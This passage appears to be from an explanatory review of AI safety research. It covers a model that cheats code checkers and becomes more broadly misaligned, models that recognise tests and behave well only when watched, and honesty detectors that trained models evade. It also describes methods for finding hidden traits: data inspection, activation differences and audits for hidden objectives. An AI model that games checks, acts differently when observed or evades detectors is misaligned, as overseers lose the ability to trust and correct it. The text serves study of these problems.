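Ordinary safety training on chat-style requests made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as a coding agent. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the problem was gone.

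Three measures helped:

- Stopping the model from cheating in the first place removed the cause.
- Safety training on a wider range of situations, including agent work, reduced the misbehaviour there as well.
- "Inoculation prompting" told the model during training that exploiting the checker was acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time, but the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

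Inoculation prompting is consistent with the security class result. In both cases, the instruction permitted the behaviour without changing it, so the model was less likely to generalise from it to deceit. Inoculation prompting doesn't stop the cheating, so it is best used as a backup for loopholes that developers fail to find.

The results matter for self-training because loops that reward agreement or confidence also teach models to earn reward without being right. But the Anthropic model was trained on text that described this behavior as cheating. A model that starts giving the same answer every time may not associate that with dishonesty, so it would not necessarily become more broadly misaligned.

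### Reading the data and the difference

Before looking inside the model, a developer can inspect the training data. Reading examples one at a time works badly because each may carry only a trace of the trait. Suppose a hidden instruction makes each of the teacher's answers about 1% more likely on average. A single answer then provides almost no evidence of the instruction, but 10,000 answers together are more than 10⁴⁰ times as likely with the instruction as without it.

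A method called SALVE looks for an instruction that would explain the whole dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that SALVE approximately recovers the teacher's hidden instruction, even from data that barely changes the student. Finding a trait in the data therefore shows only that the student could have learned it, and the student still has to be checked to see whether it did.

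Predicting which traits will transfer is harder. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that a preference usually transferred only if adding the teacher's direction to the original model could make it express that preference. Someone has to suspect a trait before they can test for it this way. *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that a method for preventing transfer has the same weakness, since it works only against a known trait.

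Comparing hidden states can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on even when researchers don't know what to look for. In another 2025 paper, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues ran the same random text through a model before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the differences between the two sets of hidden states at the first few tokens, then added the result to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it wrote. The model produced text that resembled its fine-tuning data, although the random text was unrelated to that data.

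The method worked on models from 1 to 32 billion parameters, including models with false beliefs, emergent misalignment and traits from subliminal learning. An AI agent with access to these differences worked out what the fine-tuning was about much more reliably than agents that could only question the model.

Minder and colleagues warn that this may be too easy. Their models had trained repeatedly on a single subject, which left a constant trace that appeared even when the models processed unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace. A commercial model trains on thousands of kinds of task, so a hidden trait from one of them would probably be much harder to detect. Success on artificial test models is therefore at or near the upper limit of what to expect on commercial ones.

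### Inspecting commercial models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the safety report released with the model in September 2025) compared the model's internal features early and late in post-training. Features for fake or suspicious content had grown, which suggested that the model was getting better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good results had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

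The comparison covered a stage of training as well as the finished model, so it could show that the change happened during post-training. Inspecting only the finished model can reveal a feature for recognising tests, but not whether training strengthened it.

Such work doesn't yield a detection rate, because nobody has a full list of what the model learned. To measure one, researchers have to plant a trait in a model and see whether others find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to please the systems that score its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is encouraging, but access to the data may have helped as much as access to the weights, and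 all four teams knew there was something to find.

False alarms matter as much as missed detections when most models are harmless. Suppose 1 checkpoint in 100 has a dangerous trait, and an inspection flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. In 10,000 checkpoints, it would flag 90 dangerous ones and 495 harmless ones, so about 85% of its warnings would be false. The one-in-four failure among the audit teams can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate, because no team examined a harmless model.

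Features could also miss a trait, since they leave part of the hidden states unexplained. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, adds that detectors trained to spot false statements from hidden states struggle when a model has been trained to evade them. If self-training uses a detector's output as part of the reward, the model could learn to evade the detector without becoming more honest.

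Barez and colleagues argue that safety training and adversarial testing can't reliably catch a model that behaves well only because it is being watched. Inspecting a model's internals is one of the few ways to look for this, and it is most useful when developers have saved checkpoints throughout training. With only the final weights, they can't run the comparisons that researchers used to find the toxic persona feature or the growing recognition of tests.
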